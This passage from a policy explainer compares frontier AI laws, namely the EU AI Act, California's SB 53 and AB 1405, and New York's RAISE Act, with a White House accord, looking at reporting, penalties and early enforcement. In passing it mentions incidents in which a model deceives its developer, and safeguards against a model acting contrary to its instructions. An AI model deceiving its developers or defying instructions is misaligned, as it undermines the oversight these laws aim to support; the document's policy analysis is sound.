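Because the researchers changed several things together, it is hard to know which mattered most. Random assignment and central payment would be easy to copy in AI, at least where there are enough competent auditors. Repeating the measurements would be harder. An inspector with the right equipment can measure a chimney's smoke again and get a definite answer. A second team could rerun an AI auditor's tests and catch invented or misreported results, but if the tests were poor, both teams would get the same wrong answer.

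### What the laws require

Existing laws on frontier AI do more to produce information than to increase safety investment. The table compares the main laws and the voluntary accord that several American companies signed at the White House.

| | Information it yields | Safety investment it compels | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Incident reports, and whatever the European Commission demands | Testing, security and steps to reduce serious risks | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15m if that is more |
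| California's SB 53 | Published safety plans, test summaries and incident reports | Whatever the developer's own plan promises | $1m per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety plans and faster incident reports | Mostly what the developer's own plan promises | $1m, then $3m for repeat violations |
| California's AB 1405 | A public register of AI auditors | None from developers | None for developers |
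| White House accord | Whatever the outside auditors disclose | Internal controls, if companies keep their word | None |

The EU's law is the strongest. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, test their models, and order developers to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. Developers of the most powerful models must look for serious risks and reduce them whether or not they have promised to.

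How much developers must spend on safety is less clear. The EU AI Act doesn't define an acceptable level of risk, and the code of practice that most leading developers have signed lets each company propose its own criteria, which the Commission can challenge. (Meta refused to sign.) The Act also focuses on models that companies put on the European market, so it may do less about accidents with models that developers use only internally.

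California's SB 53 relies on developers' own promises, which it makes legally binding. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. But a developer can promise little, or weaken its plan later if it publishes the change and gives a reason. The law does cover developers' internal use of their models to some extent, because they must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks they have found in it.

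SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, but it probably would not have applied to the Medicare break-in, which OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia about. The law mainly covers incidents that kill or injure someone, cause a catastrophe, or involve a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A narrow definition saves officials from reading thousands of trivial reports, but it also excludes many of the near misses from which they could learn most.

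New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents and creates an office to oversee them. The office might matter more than the shorter deadline, since someone has to understand the reports. Illinois also has its own law, SB 315.

The fines in California and New York are too small to deter a large developer by themselves. A $1 million penalty wouldn't stop a company that could save $500 million by breaking the law, even if it was certain to be caught, unless a court counted hundreds of separate violations. The laws therefore depend on developers not wanting to be publicly known as lawbreakers.

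AB 1405, the companion law to SB 813, doesn't make any developer hire an auditor either.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the companies would police themselves. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to supervise safety. No court can enforce these promises directly, but they could still have some legal force against a listed company such as Anthropic if it misled investors about keeping them. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, so the accord risks repeating the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

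### Early signs from enforcement

An early dispute over SB 53 shows how hard it can be to hold a developer to its own plan. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said OpenAI's published plan therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting contrary to its instructions. Fortune reported that OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying the plan's wording was ambiguous and the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work by themselves for long periods.

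OpenAI may have been right about what its plan meant. But OpenAI wrote the rule and knew far more than the state about whether the model could work by itself for long periods. A regulator in that position needs either clearer rules or its own access to the model. The European Commission has the legal power to get that access, but California's attorney general would probably have to go to court for it.

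By 4 December 2026 the Commission had held its new powers for only four months, which is too short to judge them. Under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, the Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. If cases about AI take as long, a developer will have replaced its model several times before the Commission decides whether it was safe enough.
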